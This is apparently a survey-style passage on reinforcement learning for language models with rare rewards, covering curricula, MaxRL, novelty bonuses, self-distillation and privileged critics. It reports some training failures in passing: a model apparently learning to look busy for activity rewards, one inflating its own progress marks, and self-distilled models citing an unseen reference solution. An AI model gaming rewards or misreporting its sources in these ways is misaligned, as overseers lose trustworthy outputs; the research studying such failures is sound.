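The term "self-improvement" often covers training both with and without external feedback. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), requires only that the process run without continuous human involvement, and allows separate verifiers, teachers and reward models. Under that definition, a model that trains against a proof checker is improving itself. Huang and colleagues use the term for a model with no external feedback, so their limits don't apply to a model that trains against a proof checker.

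## Training experiments on problems the model almost never solves

In theory, training stalls when success is rare. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an example in which a 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs reported on GitHub. The model could run commands, edit files and read the output in a sealed container. It earned a reward of 1 if the software's tests passed and 0 if they didn't.

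In the first run, the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma then tried five more versions, adding a penalty for drift and a technique for slowing the fall in entropy, and changing how the loss was averaged. The sixth version stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. Verma had changed five settings at once in that version, so it isn't clear from the log which of them mattered.

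The stable run still didn't learn. Mean reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards came from the same tasks as before. If the passing attempts had been spread evenly across tasks, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would have had no passes. The real share was probably higher because some tasks were easier than others.

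By then Verma had added small rewards for activity, such as running commands and producing edits. These gave the attempts in a group different scores even when all of them failed the tests, so the model received an update. Verma's explanation is that the model learned to look busy. But the mean reward stayed flat, and it should have risen if the model was getting better at earning the activity rewards, so the model may not have learned to do that either.

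Verma blames mainly the sparse reward, but also the activity rewards, the size of the model and the small number of tasks. No run separates these causes, and Verma limits the conclusion to this model and set-up. As a solution, Verma proposes learning from a stronger model's token-by-token scores, but tested this only on school maths, where the gain was about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

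### Gains go mostly to problems the model can already solve

A rising average can hide the same failure. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) examines a run that trained Olmo 3 7B, an open base model, on maths problems. The model's average score on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, rose as expected. Noukhovitch then split the questions by the model's success rate before training. The hard group contained every question the model had failed in all 32 attempts, and the rest formed two equal groups with starting success rates of 3.8% and 22.7%.

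Most of the improvement came from the easiest group of questions. At the end of training, the model still failed all 32 attempts at most questions in the hard group. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more, and proposes a training method called Never Give Up to counter it in maths and code.

A model can fail a question 32 times and still be able to solve it. If its true success rate on a question is 2%, it will fail all 32 attempts about half the time. The hard group therefore probably included some questions that the model could occasionally solve. Scores on these questions should have risen slightly on a second test by chance alone, which makes the lack of improvement more striking.

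A small calculation shows why success rates near zero rise so slowly. Suppose that a single adjustable number s controls the success rate on a problem, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope of p is then p(1 − p). Training to raise the expected reward moves s in proportion to this slope, and the resulting change in p is proportional to the slope again:

change in p ∝ p²(1 − p)²

At Noukhovitch's two starting rates, a problem the model solves 22.7% of the time improves about 23 times as fast as one it solves 3.8% of the time, and a problem it never solves doesn't improve. This calculation is only a rough guide to the run, because the AIME questions weren't part of the training data and a real model has billions of shared parameters.

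The same thing happens between different methods of solving one problem. Suppose the model uses correct method A 20% of the time, correct method B 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. If each option has its own adjustable score, an average policy-gradient update raises A's score ten times as much as B's, because the model samples A ten times as often. B therefore becomes less likely relative to A, even though both are correct. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar winner-take-all effect across problems, in which training strengthens solutions that were already likely and suppresses unlikely ones. It attributes this effect to the model learning only from its own samples.

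The rarity of correct attempts may not fully explain why models fail to learn these problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) found many hard problems that stayed unlearnable under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even when the model's attempts included correct ones. Existing optimisation and sampling techniques didn't fix this. The updates from these problems had little in common with the updates from other problems, which suggests that training on other problems did little to help. If so, the model needs a first success to learn such problems, but a first success isn't enough.

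### Training only on hard problems

If easy problems dominate the updates, one remedy is to leave them out. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and MATH, a collection of competition problems. They removed the problems that the model still couldn't solve after training, sorted the rest by success rate, and trained separate copies of the model on different subsets. The "hard" subset therefore contains only difficult problems that the model could solve after training.

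Success rates on the hard subset barely rose during training. The table shows the effect on new problems, measured as pass@128 (in per cent) after 512 training steps.

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard problems only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy problems only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

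Hard-only training beat the other two kinds on all three tests. Its advantage over the untrained model is much less certain. It scored 1.1 points higher on OlympiadBench and 0.2 points higher on MATH-500, a difference of one problem, but 0.9 points lower on Minerva. The evidence is stronger that training on hard problems avoided most of the drop in pass@128 that training on easy problems caused.

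Nguyen and colleagues then continued the hard-only run to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 and average accuracy on MATH-500 both fell, because the model was forgetting how to solve easier problems. But pass@128 kept rising on the problems the base model had never solved. Some rise would appear by chance, since a score of zero can't fall, but training on the full dataset didn't produce a comparable gain. Overall pass@k can therefore fall while the model learns to solve new problems.

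They attribute the pattern to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to keep relying on what it learned first. To test this while controlling everything the network had seen, they trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others. They then applied GRPO, rewarding only correct labels. When they started from the pretrained network, training on common digits or on an even mix lowered pass@k. Training on rare digits raised it at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones. Pass@k did not fall in this way when the network started from random values.

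The evidence on mechanism is less direct for language models. Nguyen and colleagues took four models trained with reinforcement learning and predicted their outputs by extrapolating linearly from the starting model. The predictions had a divergence of only 0.04 to 0.13 from the actual outputs, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on text. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts features the model already has. But the models also learned from different data, which may explain part of the gap.

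Other experiments also disagree about whether to concentrate on hard problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports a notable improvement in pass@k from focusing on problems with a low chance of success. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model trained with GRPO did worse as its training problems got harder. Its average score on five tests fell from 42.0% to 39.2%, 37.7% and 35.5% over four increasingly difficult subsets of MATH. These findings are compatible if training on hard problems adds a few rare solutions but makes the model less reliable on everything else. That would hurt a user who makes one attempt but help one who can check a hundred.

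### Curricula, hints and replay

Many teams do the opposite and, like DAPO, drop every group in which all attempts score the same. On hard problems, this can require many extra attempts. At a success rate of 1%, filling a batch with 256 groups of 16 that have mixed scores takes roughly 1,700 groups, or 27,600 attempts. If the dataset also contains easier problems, most of the batch will come from those. Dropping groups makes the updates steadier but doesn't make the model more likely to solve the dropped problems.

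A curriculum starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. For coding, Verma suggests starting with single shell commands, then moving to interactive shell sessions, and then to repairs in an environment where the model succeeds more often, with SWE-bench kept for testing. Verma hadn't tried this on the failed task. It would work only if skill at the easier stages raised the success rate at the next one above zero. Noukhovitch's results suggest that this isn't guaranteed, and *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* warns that mixing easy problems into the training set can do harm.

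Hints temporarily make the hard problem itself easier. *POPE* (2026), a later version of the same work, lets the model use part of a known solution during training but not afterward. In the earlier example of a 100-step task where the model gets each step right 95% of the time, supplying the first 60 steps in the prompt would raise the success rate from 0.6% to 13% and cut the share of groups of 16 attempts with no success from 91% to 11%.

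Training on the hinted problem can also improve performance without the hint. If the model learned to do the last 40 steps perfectly, its success rate on the whole problem would rise from 0.6% to 4.6%, even with no improvement on the first 60. About half of the groups without hints would then contain at least one success, so training could continue without hints. This only works if the model can reach the point where the hint ends. If its own attempts take a different route, practice at finishing someone else's solution may not help much.

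*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) addresses problems on which even hundreds of attempts produce no correct answer. It observes that ordinary training can make the model more reliable on easier problems without raising its upper limit, and its method pushes the model past that limit. *LatentRevise*, by Guo, Han and colleagues, starts from a failed attempt, which shows where the reasoning went wrong. It then revises the attempt in the model's internal representation, using the known answer as an anchor, to recover a training signal. Both methods use help from outside the model's ordinary samples, which the theory requires when the success rate is zero.

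Replay saves a rare success and trains on it more than once. At a success rate of one in 1,000, each correct attempt takes about 1,000 tries to produce, so using it for a single update is wasteful. But the saved attempt gradually goes out of date as the model's probabilities change, and the update is biased unless the training program corrects for this. Repetition could also teach the model one particular answer instead of a method.

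The same danger applies to worked solutions. In an experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a teacher's derivations raised success on the 60 hard problems they covered from 12% to 59%, but results on the other 293 hard training problems and a separate test set didn't improve. These problems were so rarely solved that the experiment could have missed a benefit to problems of middling difficulty. Even so, better results on the problems with worked solutions are poor evidence that a model has learned something it can use on other problems.

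### Giving rare successes more weight

Training can also give more weight to the successes that the model does find. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate p. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the average of log p instead. By the chain rule,

∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

so a problem with a 1% success rate gets 100 times the weight that it would have under the ordinary objective, and one with a 50% success rate gets only twice the weight. An increase from 1% to 2% now counts for as much as one from 50% to 100%.

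This gradient has a simple meaning. The success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct attempts z, so

∇ log p = (1/p) · Σ π(z)·∇ log π(z), summed over correct attempts

This is the average gradient of the attempts that succeed. A program can estimate it by adding up the gradients of the correct attempts in a group and dividing by the number of correct attempts, where ordinary reinforcement learning would divide by the number of all attempts. After subtracting a baseline, the advantage becomes

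Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / r̄

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. The table compares the advantages in a group of eight, with the figure for a correct attempt followed by the figure for a wrong one.

| Correct attempts | No division | GRPO | Log objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no update | no update | no update |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7.00 / −1.00 |
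| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +3.00 / −1.00 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.33 / −1.00 |

In the earlier one-number example, the problem with a 22.7% success rate improved about 23 times as fast as the one with a 3.8% success rate. GRPO's weighting reduces that ratio to about 11, and the log objective reduces it to about 4.

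The full weight of 1/p would require unlimited sampling. Tajwar and colleagues show this by expanding the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, and a group of N attempts can estimate the first N. Differentiating those terms gives an average weight of (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which never exceeds N. With 16 attempts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 15, instead of the 100 it would get under log p. More attempts therefore bring the objective closer to log p, and they also make the estimate less noisy.

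Their method, MaxRL, did well in several settings. In one, the researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters on a million mazes, after some supervised training so that its success rate wouldn't start at zero. The model learned more from 4 attempts per maze with MaxRL than from 128 with RLOO, a standard method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. GRPO with 128 attempts also trailed MaxRL with 16. The researchers tested the model on 256 mazes it hadn't seen.

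One experiment trained a model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for up to 50 passes over the same training problems. GRPO improved faster at first, so stopping both runs early would have favored it, but it peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 and continued to improve, with a much smaller loss in pass@k.

The largest tests used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Tajwar and colleagues trained them with MaxRL on about 50,000 maths prompts for 1,000 steps, with 16 attempts per prompt, and compared the results with GRPO on four benchmarks. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same coverage. These gains carried over to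 new problems without hints or other help at test time.

They still need a first success. MaxRL makes no update from a group of attempts that all fail, so the model can improve on a problem it never solves in training only through practice on other problems. MaxRL also gives the same extra weight to every correct attempt at a problem, so in the example with methods A and B, both scores would rise faster, but A's would still rise ten times as fast as B's.

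### Keeping rare methods alive

A novelty bonus changes the balance between A and B by giving unusual correct attempts a larger reward. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on logic puzzles and then evaluating it on difficult mathematics. The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at the start, so they first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those that a program had confirmed as correct, and then used reinforcement learning.

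Their bonus rewards a correct attempt more if its reasoning would have been improbable for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning began. That model stays frozen, so novelty is measured against the same baseline throughout training. Wrong attempts get no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for improbable nonsense. Unlike the exploration bonuses used for *Montezuma's Revenge*, this one is given only after a success, so it preserves rare solutions but doesn't help the model find the first one.

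On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, pass@32 rose at each stage:

| Stage | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with the novelty bonus | 36% |

The last two rows are alternatives that start from the same fine-tuned model, so the bonus adds seven solved problems out of 100 on this test. That difference is small enough that a repeat could give a noticeably different figure. On two other maths benchmarks, the version with the bonus scored 6.0 and 3.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model.

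None of the additional training contained mathematics, so the model can't have improved by memorising similar problems. It had learned mathematics earlier, and Maniparambil and colleagues think the puzzle training improved how it searched for and checked solutions. The puzzle training transferred much more broadly than the teacher's derivations did in *What Outcome RL Buys*. This may be because the puzzle solutions taught general habits, such as trying a hypothesis and then abandoning it, while the derivations taught facts about particular problems.

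To see what changed, the researchers built a classifier that labelled each passage of reasoning by its function. On the maths problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average length of the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking from 3.2 passages to 6.6. But the number of hypotheses proposed per attempt fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and backtracking fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The novelty bonus brought both back towards their earlier levels. Both were also more common in solutions to problems that only the bonus-trained model solved, which fits the idea that a model needs to be able to change course when its first approach fails.

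With long enough training, the loss of alternatives may also lower accuracy. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports sudden drops in accuracy late in training for Qwen and Phi models under GRPO and four variants, two of which penalized drift from a reference model. The paper attributes the drops to strategy collapse, in which the model puts nearly all of its probability on one way of solving a problem.

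They define a strategy by how attempts affect one another during training. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of attempt i's log-probability. If Uᵢ·Uⱼ is positive, making attempt j more likely also makes attempt i more likely. Attempts belong to the same strategy if they reinforce one another and respond similarly to updates from other attempts. On a set of maths problems, this grouping largely matched the solution methods that a separate language model identified by reading the answers.

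Their theorems say that, under certain assumptions, GRPO and similar methods concentrate probability on one strategy, while good accuracy across many problems requires several. They also prove that a fixed drift penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward is far enough ahead of the next best. To detect the process during training, they measure how far the attempts in a group push the model's outputs in the same direction:

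MEI = ‖v₁ + … + v_G‖² / (‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_G‖²)

Here v is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. The index is about 1 when the attempts are unrelated and G when they all push the scores in the same direction. In a GRPO run, it crossed the warning threshold of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy collapsed. Such an early warning indicates that strategies may be narrowing, but not when accuracy will collapse.

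The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model several prompts for each training problem, each naming a different method without any calculations or answers. A regularisation term stops training from favouring one method at the expense of the rest. A separate language model writes the prompts before training, but during testing the trained model has to suggest its own method. Across tests in mathematics, science and programming, the largest gains were 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. The benefit therefore lasts without the outside prompts, although a suggested method helps on a hard problem only if the model can sometimes carry it through to a correct answer.

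## Training experiments on learning more from each attempt

The methods in the previous section mostly changed which problems the model practised on, or how much weight a success received. Other methods try to learn more from each attempt, for example by scoring individual steps or by using the error message from a failure. These methods save different resources (attempts, training steps, hours of computing, human labels or distinct problems), and one that greatly reduces the use of one resource may not reduce the use of the others.

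### Scoring steps and partial progress

From 2023, several teams trained process reward models, such as the step scorer in *DeepSeekMath*. These are separate networks that estimate a reward for each step of an attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, note that the extra network takes up a lot of memory and usually learns from single-number rewards itself, either final results or estimates of how often an intermediate point leads to success. It therefore spreads the information in those rewards over the steps without adding much to it.

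A general-purpose language model can now do the scoring without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate an attempt on a 20-point scale. They average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using the one score it writes. In one example, the model compared a correct solution to a database task with a flawed one 100 times. When it wrote scores from 1 to 5, the two tied 88 times and the correct one scored higher 12 times. The averaged 20-point score removed the ties but turned some of them into mistakes, with the correct solution scoring higher 77 times and the flawed one 23 times.

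To use this in training, Kwok and colleagues added the score to GRPO's usual reward for a correct answer. Each maths answer gets one score for its whole chain of reasoning, so the score doesn't locate the faulty step. But it gives different rewards to different wrong answers, so a group in which every attempt fails can still produce an update. With Qwen3-8B on MATH, this reduced the number of optimizer steps needed to reach a given accuracy by about 10%, which makes training about 1.1 times as sample-efficient. That count leaves out the computing the verifier needs to compare attempts, so total computing may fall by less than 10% or even rise.

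The same paper reports a larger gain in robotics, where the verifier used video frames to score progress throughout each attempt. On a task with a ketchup bottle, the robot policy needed about 1.8 times fewer steps in the environment, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. The maths gain may be smaller partly because an 8-billion-parameter model can already solve many MATH problems, which leaves fewer all-failed groups where the method can help.

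A dense reward can also reinforce useless actions. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to play text games, such as finding ingredients in a house and cooking a meal. After each game, the model marked each of its actions as useful or not. It marked checking its inventory as useful 81% of the time, although this does not advance the game. A model trained on these marks used 24% of its actions to check its inventory.

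Their remedy is a second reward for accurate marking. It compares the model's average mark for its own actions with the share of the maximum score it earned, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second reward is +1 if the two differ by no more than 0.1, and falls steadily to −1 at a difference of 0.6. Averaged over unseen tasks in three environments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 22.3% of the time after training on the game score alone, 27.4% with the biased marks and 30.5% with the correction. The correction depends on a game score that gives partial credit. With a pass-or-fail reward that is almost always zero, it would mainly teach the model to mark everything as useless.

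### Training a model towards its own second reading

A failed program often comes with an error message, which a pass-or-fail reward discards. Hübotter and colleagues use it in a method called self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question x. Call one of them y.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, f also includes that attempt as a sample solution.
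3. The training program shows the same model the question and the feedback, followed by the original attempt. The model writes nothing new. The program only records the probabilities that the model now gives to the possible next tokens at each point in the attempt.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these revised ones.

The model with the feedback is called the teacher and the model without it the student. The loss adds up the difference between them over all positions t in the attempt:

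L(θ) = Σₜ KL( πθ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad[ πθ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ] )

Here y₍<t₎ is the attempt up to position t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero where the teacher and student assign the same probabilities. The stopgrad operator holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

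Written as a policy gradient, this uses the same advantage as on-policy distillation, but for every possible next token v instead of only the one that the model wrote:

A(v) = log πθ(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) − log πθ(v | x, y₍<t₎)

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after the `n`, the model gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and that seeing the feedback changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. Then "+ 1" gets an advantage of −1.5 and the bracket gets +2.1, even though the model didn't write a bracket there. Tokens whose probabilities barely change get an advantage near zero. GRPO would give the same advantage to every token in the attempt, including the function's name. The extra computation is one pass over the finished attempt,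 which is much faster than generating it.

On 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. An improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%, and SDPO matched that with a quarter of the attempts. The training reward came from a random half of the tests used for the final score, apparently on the same problems, so these results are weak evidence about how the model would do on new problems.

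Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on new questions in four sciences and on choosing the right software tool. These environments returned only a score, so SDPO used as feedback another attempt that had succeeded. The table shows the best accuracy, in per cent, that each method reached within five hours on the same hardware.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
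|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO did better than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, and its average is about three points higher. Without the chemistry result with Olmo, where SDPO passed GRPO's five-hour score in 50 minutes, the average difference is about one point. The table shows the best score reached, so it would not show a later decline.

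The gain on code could come from the extra information in the feedback or from having a separate score for each token. To test this, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per attempt. This version still beat GRPO, so the information helps by itself. Separate scores for the 100 most likely tokens at each position helped further. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages as feedback, 42.6% with only sample solutions and 48.3% with both. Adding the original attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to stay close to that attempt.

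SDPO relies on the model's ability to use feedback, which is weaker in small models. It outperformed GRPO only slightly on Qwen3-0.6B, and the gap grew with model size up to 8 billion parameters. In the older Qwen2.5 family, it did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and better at 7 billion. Mixing the two methods' advantage estimates, with a 90% weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

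With feedback, a model can also learn before its first success, which isn't possible with GRPO. The researchers took nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, or roughly one in 2,000 per attempt, and trained the model on each problem separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling and 36% for a long conversation in which the model kept seeing new feedback. For most of these problems, the teacher couldn't write a correct solution at the start either, so its revised probabilities can help even when it can't solve the problem. The researchers kept only problems that at least one method had solved, so these percentages overstate success rates on hard problems in general. The experiment also doesn't test whether training on one problem helps the model solve others.

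### Leaked answers and lost caution

In mathematics, the teacher often gets a reference solution instead of an error message, and the method can fail badly. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way that was given a statistics question with no solution in its prompt. The model wrote "the reference solution says" and gave an answer that contradicted its own calculation. Mentions of an unseen solution became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

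They explain this by a gap that the student can't close. Let R be the reference solution, X the question and Y the next token. For a teacher that depends on R, the training loss splits into two parts:

L = L\* + I(Y; R | X, earlier tokens)

L\* measures how far the student is from the average teacher, averaged over the reference solutions the question might have come with. The second term is the information the reference solution gives about the next token, and changing the student can't reduce it. Suppose a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, equally likely to be the reference, and the teacher starts the way its reference does 90% of the time. A student that doesn't know which solution the teacher has does best by starting each way half the time, which leaves a loss of 0.53 bits on that token.

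The second term has no effect on the gradient on average, but each individual update also pulls the student towards the particular solution supplied with that problem. Yang and colleagues argue that these pulls dominate once the student is close to the average teacher, and that the model then begins to memorise which solution goes with which problem. The theorem proves that the gap exists, but the claim that the gap causes the decline rests on their experiments. In these, the distance between teacher and student soon stopped shrinking, whereas it kept shrinking with a separate, larger teacher that saw only the question.

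In their fix, RLSD, the correctness of the answer determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects only by how much. Tokens that the teacher prefers get a larger increase in a correct attempt, and tokens that it disfavours get a larger decrease in a wrong one. On visual reasoning tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLSD did better after 200 training steps than GRPO after 400. But RLSD multiplies GRPO's advantage, so a group in which every attempt fails still produces no update. *CEPO* (2026), which proposes another variant, found that on four of five benchmarks, SDPO and a similar method left a model worse than it was before training.

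Imitating an informed teacher also changes how the model reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems. Without help, it solved 30%, wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times. With the full solution in its prompt, it solved 98% in about 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times. These words often mark where a model detects a mistake, and they are of little use when the solution is in the prompt.

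The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each type. Training on the unaided answers slightly lowered its score on the AIME 2024 competition, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. This comparison alone can't show whether the score fell further because those answers contained less hesitation or because they were shorter.

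SDPO had a similar effect. With full solutions as feedback, it cut the AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up of a solution, without the long reasoning before it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the short, confident answers SDPO produces work well in chemistry because the training and test questions are alike. New maths problems vary more, so a model needs to be able to reconsider its first approach.

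Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, describe a more general mismatch. The teacher may favour one style of solution when the reward accepts several, and it shares the student's systematic errors. They use a simplified model in which the reward is highest at parameters θ\*, and imitation would lead to θ\* + b. If λ is the weight on imitation relative to the reward, training ends at

θ\* + (λ / (1 + λ)) · b

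With equal weights, the result ends up halfway between the two, no matter how long training continues. Imitation therefore helps most early on, when the reward gives little guidance, and hurts later.

I-SDPO therefore uses self-distillation only for groups in which every attempt failed, and GRPO for the rest. With 16 attempts per group, every attempt fails in 19% of groups at a success rate of 10%, but in only 0.3% at a success rate of 30%, so I-SDPO uses self-distillation less often as the model improves. On the same four sciences, I-SDPO averaged 70.3%, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. However, GRPO alone averaged 71% with Qwen3-8B and 63% with Olmo in the five-hour runs by Hübotter and colleagues, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

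Tasks with many turns are harder still. In *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that used tools to solve maths problems and search for information. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.0% on ten benchmarks before training, 56.5% after GRPO, 55.4% after SDPO, 52.7% after RLSD, which was designed to prevent leaks, and 34.3% after plain self-distillation. The methods ranked in the same order on two other models. Wu and colleagues observed that a search result made the student much less certain about what to do next, while the teacher confidently followed the route in its examples. Their own method, which pulls the student towards the teacher where the teacher remains comparatively uncertain and pushes it away elsewhere, averaged 59.6%.

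*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead blends the teacher's and student's probabilities, with more weight on the student's where the two disagree strongly. The paper reports gains over both GRPO and SDPO in science, and that SDPO's performance gradually declined on science questions from outside the training set.

Even where SDPO works, it needs careful tuning. In the LiveCodeBench runs, using the latest version of the model as the teacher gave a best accuracy of 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. Freezing the teacher at its starting point gave 48.8%, and keeping it close to its starting point gave 50.6%. A team that tried only the latest model as the teacher would have concluded that SDPO is worse than GRPO.

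### Giving the answer to the critic instead

A reference solution can also help training without becoming something for the model to imitate. The second network that PPO uses for its baseline, known as a value function or critic, predicts how an unfinished attempt will turn out. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give this network extra information z, such as the correct answer, and hide it from the model being trained. The advantage of the token at position t is

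Aₜ = R − V(hₜ, z)

where R is the final reward, hₜ is everything written before that token, and V is the critic's prediction.

This leaves the training objective unchanged. For any baseline b that doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next, the average effect on the gradient is

Σ π(a)·b·∇log π(a) = b·∇Σ π(a) = b·∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible next tokens a. A good prediction makes the updates less noisy, and a bad one makes them noisier, but neither gives the model a different goal. Self-distillation has no such guarantee.

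In the earlier primes problem, writing that 17 + 11 is 27 cut the model's chance of success from 75% to zero. With an accurate critic, that step gets an advantage of −0.75, and everything after it gets 0 because the attempt had already failed. The correct additions before the mistake still get a penalty in this attempt, which only successful attempts containing the same additions can cancel. A critic given the number 77 may more easily distinguish promising attempts from ones that can no longer succeed.

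Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, predicting what programs do, and Sudoku. The critic with extra information gave the highest training reward in all four set-ups for the same number of attempts. The largest gain over an ordinary critic was in Sudoku, where the extra information was the completed grid. The programming task had no answer key, so the critic received the other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. This was enough to beat GRPO, which an ordinary critic had not done.

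The evidence is still thin, because the results are training rewards from two or three runs per method. The critic also needs processors that GRPO doesn't, so the method may save attempts without saving computing. It still needs tuning. One setting controls how far the advantage relies on the critic's later predictions, and changing it from 1 to 0.999888 noticeably improved the results on logic puzzles. The critic can't use an error message from the current attempt, because the message depends on the tokens the model chose, so the method can't use the feedback from which SDPO learned before its first success. If the model has never solved a problem and the critic correctly predicts failure, every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

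### Choosing which answers people compare

When the reward comes from human preferences, the scarce resource is usually people's time. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of comparisons by choosing which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, each a choice between two answers, their method matched the results of a standard method with 200,000.

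The standard method collects all its comparisons from the starting model, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the language model. The new method updates both models after every 64 labels, so later comparisons use the improved model's answers. Earlier attempts at continuous training tended to collapse after a while. The new method prevents this by adding a small positive number to every reward signal, which makes each sampled answer slightly more likely than it would otherwise be.

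The method chooses comparisons by estimating where its reward model is unsure. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model's main network, each starting from different random values, and each predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. For every prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The method then requests a preference for the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

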